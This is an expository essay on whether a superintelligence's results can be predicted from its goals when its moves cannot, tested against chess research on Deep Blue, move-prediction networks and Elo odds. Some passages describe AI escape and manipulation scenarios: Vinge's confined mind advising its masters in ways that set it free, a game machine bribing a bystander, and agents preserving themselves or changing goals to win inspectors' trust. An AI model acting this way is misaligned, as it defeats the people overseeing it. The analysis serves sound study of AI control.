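# Predicting what a superhuman intelligence will achieve without predicting what it will do

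## What is claimed: unforeseeable moves, foreseeable results

A weak chess player facing a grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's moves, but can predict with near certainty that the grandmaster will win.

Several writers on artificial intelligence argue that anyone who knew what a superintelligence was trying to achieve could foresee that it would probably succeed, even though nobody could foresee what it would do step by step. A superintelligence is a mind, most likely a machine, far more capable than any human at nearly every kind of thinking. Some of these writers conclude that its goal is the one thing we can know about such a future, so choosing that goal before the machine exists is the one real chance people have to shape what comes after. This reasoning developed as a reply to the gloomier view that we can know nothing about a world containing minds greater than ours.

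### Vinge's wall

Vernor Vinge, a mathematics teacher at San Diego State University, first met the problem while writing science fiction. In March 1966 the magazine *Analog* published his story "Bookworm, Run!", which extrapolated from the technology of the day. He thought the important sequel would be about the first human being with amplified intelligence, but he never wrote it. When he once tried something similar, the editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge told the anecdote in his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, in a passage that is reproduced in *Vinge law* on LessWrong, a discussion forum and wiki. He concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He also thought the problem extended beyond fiction. A bright fellow like Mark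 Twain could predict television, he wrote, but a dog never could, and history would likewise reach a place "where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied".

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival the Singularity, the point at which "our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had already run into "an opaque wall across the future", because their most diligent extrapolations soon led to the unknowable, which they could once have placed millions of years away. He distinguished a weakly superhuman mind, which is human-like but faster, from a strongly superhuman mind, which differs in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human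 insight from a thousand years of doggy living. Vinge believed that the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about the strong sort, and the more he thought about that world, the stranger it looked to him.

Vinge may not have meant "unknowable" literally. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea, and Vinge replied to the thirteen who did. Vinge reduced his thesis to two claims: that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for a few more years, and that its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past ones. He admitted that he had no conclusive argument for anything stronger, though his intuition still favoured it, and said that he liked to speculate about superhumans anyway. In the mailing-list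 message *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that the word was not meant literally.

The strong reading survived anyway. In a 2007 blog post, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted talk of the singularity into three schools and listed Vinge as the advocate of one, the "Event Horizon" (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2007). Its more modest core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and that the future will then be different in kind, weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that only a mind at least as intelligent as a superhuman one could tell what it would do, and that the future after its creation is therefore "absolutely unpredictable". LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis* keeps the strong claim and explains the name. On this view, we cannot see beyond the singularity, just as we cannot see beyond the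 event horizon of a black hole.

### The standard answer

The same LessWrong entry contains the reply that being less intelligent than a superintelligence rules out only some predictions about it. In particular, if we can predict its goals, we can predict that it will probably achieve them, even if we do not know how.

The reply has hardly changed since. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page in the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of Stockfish 17, a chess program that no human can match. We could not predict its moves in a game against us, but we could easily predict that it would win. The page extends the point to AIs that act in the wider world, claiming that as they grow more intelligent, their exact steps become harder to predict but it becomes easier to predict that they will achieve their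 goals.

It is important to distinguish four terms. An *action* is a single step that an agent takes, such as a chess move or a turn at a junction. An agent is anything that chooses its steps to bring about a result. An *outcome* is the situation the steps lead to, described in broad terms, such as White having won or the passenger being at the airport. A *goal* is the kind of outcome the agent chooses its actions to bring about. *Ability* is how reliably the agent achieves its goal. The line between action and outcome depends on when we look at the result, since capturing the opponent's queen is the outcome of a few moves and also a step towards checkmate. "Goal" here means a final goal, one that an agent pursues for its own sake.

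Goal and ability can vary separately. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and argues that more or less any level of it could be combined with more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Predicting what a machine will achieve therefore requires knowing both its goal and its ability, since neither can be inferred from the other.

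### Four claims in one inference

The argument goes from chess to a conclusion about controlling AI through four separate claims. Each claim adds a premise that the one before it does not supply, so a reader can accept the first, or the first two, without accepting the rest.

The *action claim* is that a weaker mind cannot foresee the exact moves of a stronger one. The usual argument is that anyone who could foresee the moves could play them, and would then be just as strong. The claim does not rule out less exact predictions. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defends a version on which nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even knowing its final goals, but he allows that statistical guesses could beat chance.

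The *outcome claim* is that we can foresee the result of those moves from the stronger agent's goal and ability. The action claim doesn't support this. If a stranger drives out of a car park, a bystander can't foresee which turns the car will take or where it will be in an hour. To predict where the driver will arrive, the bystander needs to know where the driver is trying to go and that the driver is able to get there.

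Then comes the *only-goals claim*, that goals are the only feature of a world run by superhuman intelligence that we can predict. One may accept that goals make a forecast possible without accepting that nothing else does. The added premise is a negative one, that every other way of forecasting fails, and there are several candidates for it to rule out. Bostrom lists three ways to predict the motives of a superintelligence:

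- The first goes through its designers. If they are able to build in a goal that the machine stably pursues, we can predict that it will pursue that goal.
- The second goes through inheritance. A digital mind copied from a human brain might keep some of the human's motives, if the copying and later enhancement do not corrupt them.
- The third can do without detailed knowledge of the final goal. Some means, such as staying in existence, are useful for a wide range of ends, so we may expect a capable agent to seek them whatever it is ultimately after.

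An example in LessWrong's article on uncertainty about smarter agents resembles Bostrom's third route. Suppose explorers found a giant alien machine full of superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently and that somebody very clever had designed them, even if they had no idea what the electricity was for. Yampolskiy relays a forecast that doesn't depend on goals at all: given how well we know chemistry, even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. A defender of the only-goals claim has to hold that such forecasts either fail or are too uninformative to matter.

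The *leverage claim* concludes that setting the AI's goals beforehand is our only, or main, means of control. This moves from prediction to control, and it is possible to have one without the other. Astronomers predict eclipses but can't control them, while a passenger who can reach the handbrake has some control over a drive without foreseeing any of it. The leverage claim therefore follows only if the makers can set the AI's goal and have it stay set, and if nobody can correct or stop the AI once it is running.

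In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarised the argument he found in the work of Yudkowsky's institute, which SI was an earlier name for (Karnofsky, 2012). According to this argument, an AI vastly more intelligent than humans will probably have a utility function (a scoring of possible outcomes) and will try to maximise it. The AI will be powerful enough to reshape the world to that end, and humans will not be able to prevent this, so it is crucial that the function be reasonably in harmony with what humans want. This conclusion depends heavily on the claim that humans will not be able to prevent the AI from reshaping the world.

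Vinge had already argued for that part in 1993. If you were confined to your house, he wrote, with limited data access to masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, then over a period of years, by your clock, you could surely come up with helpful advice that would incidentally set you free. He was no more hopeful about writing rules of conduct into the machine's mind, because he expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able, and that competition would favour machines without them. But he thought humans might have some influence at the start. He wrote that we are "the initiators", with the freedom "to establish initial conditions", which he did not say had to be goals. He added that, as with an avalanche, it may not be clear which nudge is the right one.

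The leverage claim best fits the scenario of a *seed AI*, a term Yudkowsky coined for a first AI that can repeatedly improve its own design until it far exceeds its makers. According to LessWrong's *Seed AI*, such a program would probably begin with minimal intelligence and rewrite its own source code without human intervention, so success would depend on "adequate starting conditions". If people can act only at the start, they can control the outcome only through what they fix then.

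### What the outcome claim needs

Both the forecast and the hope of steering by it depend on the outcome claim, so it matters when that claim can fail. A car ride shows this better than a chess game. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined being in a city he did not know while a friend drove him to the airport. He could foresee the arrival but none of the turns. He noted that a passenger in that position must believe that the friend wants him to make the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city. For agents in general, these requirements become four conditions, any of which can fail on an ordinary drive.

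**The agent has one stable goal.** Halfway to the airport, the friend learns that a child has fallen ill at school and turns the car round. The passenger's prediction fails because the destination changed, even though the friend is a good driver and was heading to the airport at first. Bostrom argues that a capable agent has a reason to keep its present goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He also lists exceptions, such as an agent that might change its goals to win the trust of others who can inspect them, or discard part of a goal if storing it takes more resources than that part is ever likely to justify. An agent with competing goals can also be hard to predict. A friend torn between the airport and a football match may take a route that neither errand would lead anyone to expect.

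**We know the goal.** The passenger can't predict where the drive will end without knowing where the friend is heading. If the city has two airports and the friend is heading for the other one, excellent driving will only get the passenger to the wrong place sooner. Bostrom's first route to prediction likewise applies only if the designers succeed in giving the machine the goal they meant to give it. Yampolskiy adds that people may know a system's goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better", which is about as informative as knowing that the friend is driving somewhere nice.

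**The agent is strong enough for its starting position and opposition.** Suppose a flood has closed the only road to the airport. The friend still wants to get there and the passenger still knows it, but even the best driver in the country would miss the flight. The same driver would have arrived with time to spare if they had started on the airport side of the flood. Whether an agent is strong enough therefore depends on its circumstances as well as its skill. Yudkowsky similarly described the friend's knowledge of the city as a relation between the friend and the city. In a game, the relevant circumstances are the starting position and the opponent.

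**A forecast of the result is reassuring only if the goal settles the features we care about.** Suppose we predict that a passenger will reach the airport on time. A change of plan, a mistaken destination or a flood could make that forecast false. But it would still be true if the passenger arrived on time in a wrecked car with the luggage crushed in the boot. This condition is easy to miss in chess, because the players care only about winning. Outside games, a goal can leave out much of what we care about. Yampolskiy holds that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that the great majority of them are unsafe, most with harmful side effects.

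Deep Blue's chess games against Garry Kasparov test the action and outcome claims, Bostrom's 1998 reply to Vinge tests the only-goals claim, and the design of a seed AI tests the leverage claim. Leela Chess Zero playing without a rook and KataGo losing at Go to a weaker player test how far strength depends on the position and the opponent. Today's language-model agents test whether there is one known goal that determines the result. The 2025 forecast that a superintelligence would defeat humanity depends on most of this holding at once.

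## Deep Blue's programmers: why a stronger player's moves cannot be foreseen

In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue became the first machine to beat a reigning world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Its programmers had written every line of the program, and none of them could have beaten Kasparov. Spelled out for their case, the usual argument for the action claim has five steps:

1. Suppose one of the programmers could name, in every position, the exact move Deep Blue was about to make.
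2. That programmer could sit down opposite Kasparov and play the named moves.
3. The programmer would then be playing as well as Deep Blue.
4. None of the programmers could play that well.
5. So none of them could name every move in advance.

The argument appears in Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that dealt largely with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Vinge's principle is that in a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Anyone who writes a superhuman chess program therefore cannot foresee its moves unaided. Deep Blue's programmers could have kept that ability by storing a move of their own choosing for each position, but the program would then have played at their own level. Likewise, anyone who builds an agent smarter than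 themselves must approve its design without knowing exactly what it will do.

The argument shows that the programmers could not foresee every one of Deep Blue's moves, but they might still foresee nearly all of them, because a single move can decide a chess game. Suppose a programmer correctly predicts 39 of Deep Blue's 40 moves, and the wrong guess is a move that loses the queen. A programmer who played those predicted moves against Kasparov would lose easily, even though the forecast was nearly perfect.

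A chess program can agree with a stronger player on well over half the moves and still lose to it almost every time. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes neural networks that were trained to copy the judgements of the chess program Stockfish 16 but could not search ahead. In the smaller training runs, a network with nine million parameters (adjustable numbers) picked Stockfish's best move in about 63% of test positions. The fully trained network of that size reached an Elo rating of 2025 in a tournament where Stockfish reached 2711. Elo is a scale of playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings gives their expected scores. With a gap of 686 points, the weaker player can expect about two points from a hundred games.

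### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy generalized the argument into a proof by contradiction. A person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

Yampolskiy's proof works only if "accurately" means "without error", for the same reason as in chess. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of theorems about what AI systems and their makers cannot do, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) classified the result as proven, but not rigorously, and questioned its definition of "superhuman". Since the proof does not rule out imperfect predictions, they also asked how much predictability, short of perfection, would be sufficient, but left the question open.

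In chess, anyone who can predict a move can also play it. Elsewhere the predictor may lack the means. A shopkeeper may foresee exactly how a large chain will undercut her on each item, but not have the money to do the same. The proof is about decisions, and she could arguably still decide as the chain does. But that is a weak reason to call her the chain's equal if the same decisions don't bring her the same results.

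The proof also fails to cover a predictor who runs the program. With a second Deep Blue, the programmers could have read off the first one's moves, provided that nothing random entered the calculation. Arbital excludes this case with the words "without machine aid". A reader commenting on the entry asked whether a person could work through Deep Blue's computations on paper, but conceded that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. That is surely right, since the machine's strength came from searching huge numbers of positions in parallel. Still, someone with unlimited time and paper could produce all of Deep Blue's moves while understanding nothing about chess. To fix the proof, one has to define "smarter" relative to a time limit and a set of tools, and Yampolskiy's definition specifies neither.

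He also cites Stephen Wolfram's thesis that nobody can predict the complex behaviour of some programs without running them. This is a separate reason for unpredictability and has little to do with intelligence, since very simple programs can behave this way too. The thesis still allows prediction by running the program. That is harmless for a chess program, but a faithful run of a superintelligence would be a working superintelligence.

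Finally, a person who cannot find a move may still be able to judge it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They picked positions in which its plans seemed to draw on ideas absent from human games, and set them as puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5 to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to e3. One grandmaster moved the bishop straight to e3, but after seeing AlphaZero's line called the detour "clever" and explained how the advanced pawn would help White's attack. Before studying the solutions, this player found AlphaZero's plan in none of the four puzzles on that theme. Afterwards, the player found it in two of four new ones.

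Four puzzles are too few to show much learning. The comments are better evidence, because they show strong players following ideas they had not found themselves. Schut and colleagues also saw grandmasters mention AlphaZero's move in their notes and then choose another, so a forecast that listed several likely moves might have succeeded where a single guess failed. These findings matter for the leverage claim, which assumes that nobody can correct the machine once it is running. A supervisor who sees a move before it takes effect needs to judge it, which is easier than predicting it.

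### How often weaker predictors get the move right

Researchers have measured how well programs can guess a player's moves. In a move-matching test, a program sees a position from a real game and has to name the move the player chose. An average position has about thirty legal moves, so random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time.

Much of this work descends from Maia, a family of neural networks that Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). They trained the networks on human games to predict the likely move rather than the best one. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested the current version, Maia-3, on 884,049 positions from fast games on the website Lichess. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) tried a smaller Maia-3 on players rated above 2500, then added a chess engine's calculations and a profile of each player's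 habits. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) used the older Maia-2 at its highest setting, which imitates players rated over 2000, and compared its choices with those of sixteen leading players of the twentieth century.

In other tests, the players were machines. Besides the Stockfish experiment, Monroe and colleagues trained small networks to predict which moves Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, would play after searching ahead.

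| Predictor | Whose moves | Exact matches | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | Amateurs | 46% to just over 52% | *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* |
| Maia-3 | Lichess players of many levels | 57.1% | Monroe and colleagues |
| Maia-3, smaller version | Players rated above 2500 | 62.0% | Carlson |
| The same, with engine and player profile | Players rated above 3000 | 68.4% | Carlson |
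| Maia-2, highest setting | Kasparov | 45.2% | Sogliuzzo and colleagues |
| Small networks without search | Leela with search | 56.6–58.5% | Monroe and colleagues |
| Small network without search | Stockfish 16 | 63.0% | Ruoss and colleagues |

The studies used different positions, so small gaps between rows mean little. Carlson, for instance, counted nearly all of each game, while Monroe and colleagues left out the first ten moves because they are easy to memorise.

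The Kasparov row comes closest to a weaker player trying to foresee a champion's moves. A network imitating good club players predicted his exact move nearly half the time, and its average over all sixteen players was almost the same. A shortlist includes the move played far more often. In Carlson's test, Maia-3's five most likely moves included it about 95% of the time.

The misses, however, matter out of proportion to their number. Carlson found that when the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a mistake that lost at least the equivalent of a pawn, by the engine's evaluation, players rated above 3000 avoided it 83% of the time. A forecast based on what people usually play fails in just these positions, because strong players calculate and find something better. Adding the engine's calculations raised the match rate for these players by about seven percentage points, closing part of the gap.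 But the engine is stronger than the players, so Vinge's principle allows this improvement.

Move predictions cannot be 100% accurate, for reasons unrelated to the player's strength. Monroe and colleagues point out that Leela's play in its training games is partly random and that some positions have several best moves. In one game described by Ruoss and colleagues, their own network could force checkmate in three moves but chose a checkmate in five. It had scored both as certain wins. A forecaster who expected the quicker mate would have correctly predicted the winner despite missing the move.

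Monroe and colleagues also separate two reasons why a human move is hard to guess. Weaker players are inconsistent and might play a different move in the same position on another day, and accuracy on their games seems to level off at around 50% however good the model is. Stronger players are more consistent but more sophisticated, so larger networks keep getting better at predicting their moves. A master's move is hard to guess because the guesser has not seen what the master saw, and only this kind of difficulty supports the action claim.

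### Where prediction is easy

Vinge's principle applies only where perfect play is out of reach. Noughts and crosses has so few positions that a person can learn to play it without error, and no machine can do better than draw against that person. The person may not know which of two equally good squares the machine will take, but can list every move that keeps the draw.

Chess is a rich domain, but it too has positions where a stronger player's moves are easy to foresee. Computers have worked out the result of every ending with seven or fewer pieces, and in the simplest of these, such as king and rook against king, a club player can force the win unaided. If a check leaves Deep Blue only one legal reply, a child who knows the rules can predict it. If Kasparov takes its queen and a pawn can take back, almost anyone would expect it to recapture.

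A game stays closed only while the player cannot act outside it. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* illustrates this with a noughts-and-crosses machine that turns its own transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face. The machine's options now include much of the real world, so knowing the perfect strategy for noughts and crosses no longer helps much in predicting its moves.

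### Surprising without being stronger

An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* when people cannot think of all the strategies it might use. The classic cause is superior intelligence. In the strong form, the agent also knows facts that people do not, and they would not recognise its solution even if it were described to them. Arbital gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They would understand running river water over the walls, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they lack the physics that makes it work. The grandmasters were better placed to judge AlphaZero's moves, because the rules of chess are complete and public. Outside games, people may be unable even to judge a plan that they could not have found. Yampolskiy relays the suggestion that this is likely to happen with human psychology, since much of it is unknown and past ways of exploiting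 it have often been surprising.

But an agent can also be unpredictable because it searches where people seldom look, even if it is less competent overall. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description.

The chess evidence supports this, since strong players can be poor at predicting weak ones. In the 2020 Maia study, no version of Stockfish or Leela, which are among the strongest chess programs in the world, matched more than 46% of human moves at any level tested. Even players rated above 2800 chose the move Stockfish ranked first in only about 49% of the decisions Carlson examined. Some of the strangeness of AlphaZero's play may likewise come from its being different from human players rather than stronger. Schut and colleagues conjecture that it never acquired the rules of thumb that humans learn, such as getting the king to safety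 early, and they note that its training doesn't reward a quick win more than a slow one.

All this counts against Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. A beginner's blunder can surprise a grandmaster as much as a brilliant sacrifice. So someone who fails to foresee a player's move cannot conclude that the player is the stronger one, and needs other evidence, such as past results, before betting on that player to win.

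## Betting on Kasparov: how the winner can be known when the moves are not

Someone who cannot guess a player's next move may still have good reason to bet on that player. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asked what such a bettor believes. He imagined Kasparov playing "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not in the running for world champion. Yudkowsky is far too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. If someone asked him what either would play in a given position, he could only name the best move he could find, which would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player does not change which move he expects next.

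Believing that Kasparov is a better player than Mr. G changes how an observer expects the game to end. Every possible final position is a win for Kasparov, a draw, or a win for Mr. G, if a resignation counts as a loss. The observer gives more probability to Kasparov's wins than to Mr. G's, and the gap grows with how much better he thinks Kasparov is. This forecast is vague because each class contains a vast number of positions, but a win for Mr. G would still count against it.

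Kasparov's win over Mr. G is predictable because he wants to win and is the better player. Yudkowsky explained that he can predict the outcome because he knows and understands Kasparov's goals. Those goals cannot be the whole explanation, since Mr. G wants to win just as much and Yudkowsky knows that equally well. They still matter, though, because Kasparov would almost certainly lose if he had taken a bribe to do so.

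The airport drive is easier to forecast than a chess game because nobody is trying to keep the car away from the airport. Yudkowsky used the drive to show how unusual this kind of forecast is. One can predict where the planets will be by calculating forward step by step from where they are now. Sometimes a formula gives a shortcut. If a coin shows heads and somebody turns it over once a minute, it will show heads again after a hundred minutes, and the same rule works for any minute in between. The forecast about the friend works only for the arrival, and it doesn't require the starting address. If the friend lived across town, every turn might be different, but Yudkowsky would be just as confident of arriving. In chess he would have to know the starting position, since the stronger side loses from some positions.

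### An opponent made from your own guesses

Yudkowsky also devised a thought experiment that separates the unpredictability of a strong player from that of a random one. With Deep Blue as the strong player, it goes like this:

1. In any position where it is Deep Blue's turn, you write down a probability for each legal move.
2. A computer picks one of the moves at random, using exactly your probabilities, and plays it.
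3. You play one game against Deep Blue and another against this random player.

The random player draws its moves from your forecast for Deep Blue, so in any given position you have the same forecast for both opponents. But you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat the random player. Yudkowsky used Kasparov in his version, and thought that he could easily beat the random player but that the real Kasparov would crush him.

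The random player knows no more chess than you do, and it uses that knowledge worse. You would always play the move that looked best to you, but the random player chooses that move only with the probability you gave to Deep Blue choosing it. Suppose that in each position you give a total probability of 5% to moves that actually lose at once, because Deep Blue might have a reason for them that you can't see. Over 40 moves, the chance that the random player makes at least one of these blunders is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%, while Deep Blue would hardly ever make one.

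You can assign well-calibrated probabilities to Deep Blue's moves without knowing which moves are good. If it has twenty legal moves and you give each a 5% chance, it will play exactly one of them, so your 5% forecasts come true 5% of the time, which makes them well calibrated. But a player that picked moves at random with those probabilities would be hopeless, because it would choose the worst move as often as the best.

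A surprising move also means something different from each opponent. Suppose the opponent can put its queen where you can simply take it. You think that in 1% of such positions the offer hides a winning attack. You also think that Deep Blue always offers the queen when the attack is there, and does so only once in 10,000 times when it isn't. The chance that Deep Blue will offer its queen is then

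0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0101,

or about 1%. If the queen arrives, the chance that there is a hidden attack jumps to 0.01 ÷ 0.0101, or 99%, and you should worry. The random player also offers its queen about 1% of the time, but it does so whether or not the attack exists. The chance of an attack therefore stays at 1%, and you should take the queen.

So the surprise makes you more confident of the result you already expected, whether that was a loss to Deep Blue or a win against the random player.

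### Why the two forecasts can differ

It is in a sense inconsistent to give two opponents the same probabilities for every move but opposite chances of winning the game. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each taken in the position the earlier moves produced. If two opponents have the same move probabilities in every position, and you play the same way against both, they should win equally often.

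A *logically omniscient* reasoner, one who knows everything that follows from what it believes, could not hold both forecasts. You can, because you cannot work out everything your move forecasts imply. With twenty choices on each of 40 moves, one side alone has about 10^52 possible sequences, and nobody can add up the results of them all. You forecast the next move from the board and the result mainly from what you know about the opponent, and you never work out whether the forecasts are consistent. Anyone able to run a copy of the program would not have this conflict, because their move forecasts would be exact.

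The rules of chess determine whether the queen sacrifice works. You can see the whole board, so your uncertainty is about the consequences of facts you already have. Textbook probability theory has trouble representing this uncertainty because it assumes a reasoner knows all such consequences from the start. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, 2017) sets out a standard for reasoners who assign probabilities to logical statements and improve them over time. It treats each statement as a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. In the queen example, a share in "this sacrifice wins" would trade at one cent before Deep Blue's move and at 99 cents after it.

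### How much each forecast leaves open

The difference between knowing the moves and knowing the result can be large. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss carries one bit. Twenty equally likely moves carry log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. If Deep Blue makes 40 such moves, you face about 173 bits of uncertainty over the game. If you are 99% sure that it will win, and treat anything else as a single alternative, your uncertainty about the result is

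−0.99 × log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 × log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits.

The assumption of twenty equally likely moves is pessimistic, because predictors in the move-matching tests often named the exact move about half the time. Someone who gives one move a 50% chance and spreads the rest evenly over the other nineteen has 3.1 bits of uncertainty per move, which still adds up to 125 bits over the game.

Much of the gap between uncertainty about the winner and uncertainty about the moves, however, has nothing to do with Deep Blue. A question with two possible answers has at most one bit of uncertainty, so even someone who knew nothing about the players would be far less uncertain about the winner than about the moves. Knowing the players reduces that one bit to 0.08. The number of bits also doesn't show which player to back. If you are 99% sure of beating the random player, you have the same 0.08 bits of uncertainty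 about the result and the same 173 bits about the moves, but you would bet on yourself instead of your opponent.

Writers on AI use the term *Vingean uncertainty* for becoming less sure of an agent's exact actions, but surer of their result, as the agent becomes more capable. The move-matching tests give little support to the claim about actions, since some of the best match rates came from the strongest players. The claim about results has more support, and one can quantify it in chess.

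### From ratings to odds

Elo ratings turn a difference in strength into an expected result. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* converts a 400-point rating gap into odds of ten to one. For official ratings, the world chess federation uses a table with slightly different values, published in its rating regulations (FIDE, 2023). The last column below treats the expected score as a chance of winning, as if there were no draws.

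| Rating gap | Expected score by the formula | Expected score in FIDE's table | Uncertainty about the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points | 76% | 76% | 0.80 bits |
| 400 points | 91% | 92% | 0.44 bits |
| 800 points | 99% | 100% | 0.08 bits |

In real games, draws make an expected score of 76% different from a 76% chance of winning. In *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, Milvang (2024) analysed 7.7 million tournament games. When White was rated 2500 and Black 2300, White won about 69% of the games, drew 17% and lost 13%, so a bet on White not to lose would have succeeded about 87% of the time. Draws also become more common as players get stronger. They occurred in 22% of games where the two ratings averaged about 1800, and in 40% where they averaged about 2400. A forecaster therefore has to decide in advance whether a draw counts as success.

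The formula is hardest to check at very large rating gaps, because such games are rare. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) reports a count by the statistician Jeff Sonas of games between players rated 2600 to 2799 and opponents rated below 2000. There were only 199 such games in fifteen months, and the stronger players scored 192 points, or 96.5%. Every gap was more than 600 points, for which the formula gives at least 97%. A forecast of 97% would have been about right, but a forecast of 99% would have overestimated their score by five points.

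Part of the shortfall may arise because some of the amateurs in Sonas's count were probably underrated. Milvang notes that ratings had been deflating for years, and in March 2024, after these games, FIDE raised the lower ones towards 2000, so that a rating of 1500 became 1700. A couple of hundred games are also too few to show whether a favourite's true chance is 98% or 99.9%, and any estimate for still larger rating gaps is an extrapolation.

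An Elo rating is calculated from a player's past results. After a game, FIDE subtracts the player's expected score from the actual score, multiplies the difference by a set number and adds the result to the rating. For an established grandmaster the number is ten, so a win with an expected score of 0.76 adds 2.4 rating points. The calculation doesn't include the players' goals. Predicting a game from ratings therefore assumes that both players will try to win, as they did in the games that produced their ratings.

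Rating differences are meaningful only within a single pool of opponents, and engines and people earn their ratings in different pools. ChessBase's *Fritz 21 Handbook* warns that the numbers on engine lists come purely from games between computers. In November 2026, one such list put Stockfish at about 3650. That is 850 points above a leading grandmaster's 2800, a gap that would give Stockfish an expected score of 99.3% if both ratings came from the same pool. But if the keepers of the list added 500 points to every engine, their forecasts for games between engines would stay the same, while the gap to the grandmaster would grow by 500. The good reasons to back Stockfish against any human come from the results of games between engines and people.

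### Optimization power

Most agents have no Elo rating. For agents in general, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed measuring how small a target the agent hits. One lists the possible outcomes, ranks them by the agent's own preferences, and counts those that are at least as good as the one it brought about. The agent's *optimization power*, in bits, is

log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the actual one).

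If only one outcome in a million is as good as the one an agent achieved, the agent's optimization power is log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.9 bits. Suppose the friend driving to the airport passes twenty junctions and can go either of two ways at each, which makes 1,048,576 possible routes. If only one gets the passenger there in time, the friend who finds it has exerted 20 bits of optimization power. If 1,024 routes would do, finding one of them takes 10 bits.

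Measuring an agent's power in bits makes the prediction about outcomes more precise. Someone who believes an agent has 20 bits of power, and knows what it prefers, should expect a result in the best millionth of possible outcomes by the agent's standards. They do not need to know which of those results it will be or how the agent will get there.

The number of bits depends heavily on what counts as a random try, a problem raised in *How to measure optimisation power*. If a random try on the drive means a random turn at every junction, reaching the airport takes 20 bits. If it means dropping the car at a random spot in the city, and the airport covers a hundredth of the city, the same arrival takes only 6.6 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes the choice explicit by starting from a default distribution, which describes what one would expect if the agent did nothing or took some standard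 action. Yudkowsky thought that exact measurement was impossible outside small, formal domains and offered the definition as an ideal to approximate.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Robin Hanson objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals, so the measure doesn't isolate intelligence. Yudkowsky agreed that raw optimization power was not the same as intelligence, and in *Optimization* he had already suggested dividing it by the resources used. The distinction matters less for predicting the result, since a bad driver who can afford a taxi will also get to the airport.

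Greater ability makes a result more predictable only if the agent can influence it. Ability matters a great deal in chess and Go, slightly in blackjack, and not at all in fair roulette, so a superhuman roulette player would be no easier to bet on than anyone else.

Hanson's deeper objection to the earlier post was that if we may credit an agent with any preferences we like, we can explain any behaviour as the pursuit of some preference. For example, we could toss a coin thirty times, write down the sequence, and then decide that a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence. The mind would have hit a target with a probability of about one in a billion, and we would have to credit it with 30 bits.

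Yudkowsky answered that a supposed goal has to help predict things in advance. In terms of message length, telling somebody what an agent wants and how powerful it is should shorten their description of its future behaviour by more than the length of your message. Saying which string of thirty coin tosses the mind wanted takes thirty bits, as many as listing the tosses, so nothing is gained. "Kasparov wants to win" is a short message that helps describe every game he plays.

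Attributing a goal to something can be unnecessary even when its outcome is perfectly predictable. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky considered a coin that always comes up heads. Saying that the coin wants to come up heads adds nothing to the prediction. Attributing a goal is useful when outside disturbances make the steps hard to predict but the process still ends in the same narrow range of outcomes.

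### The pinball and the thermostat

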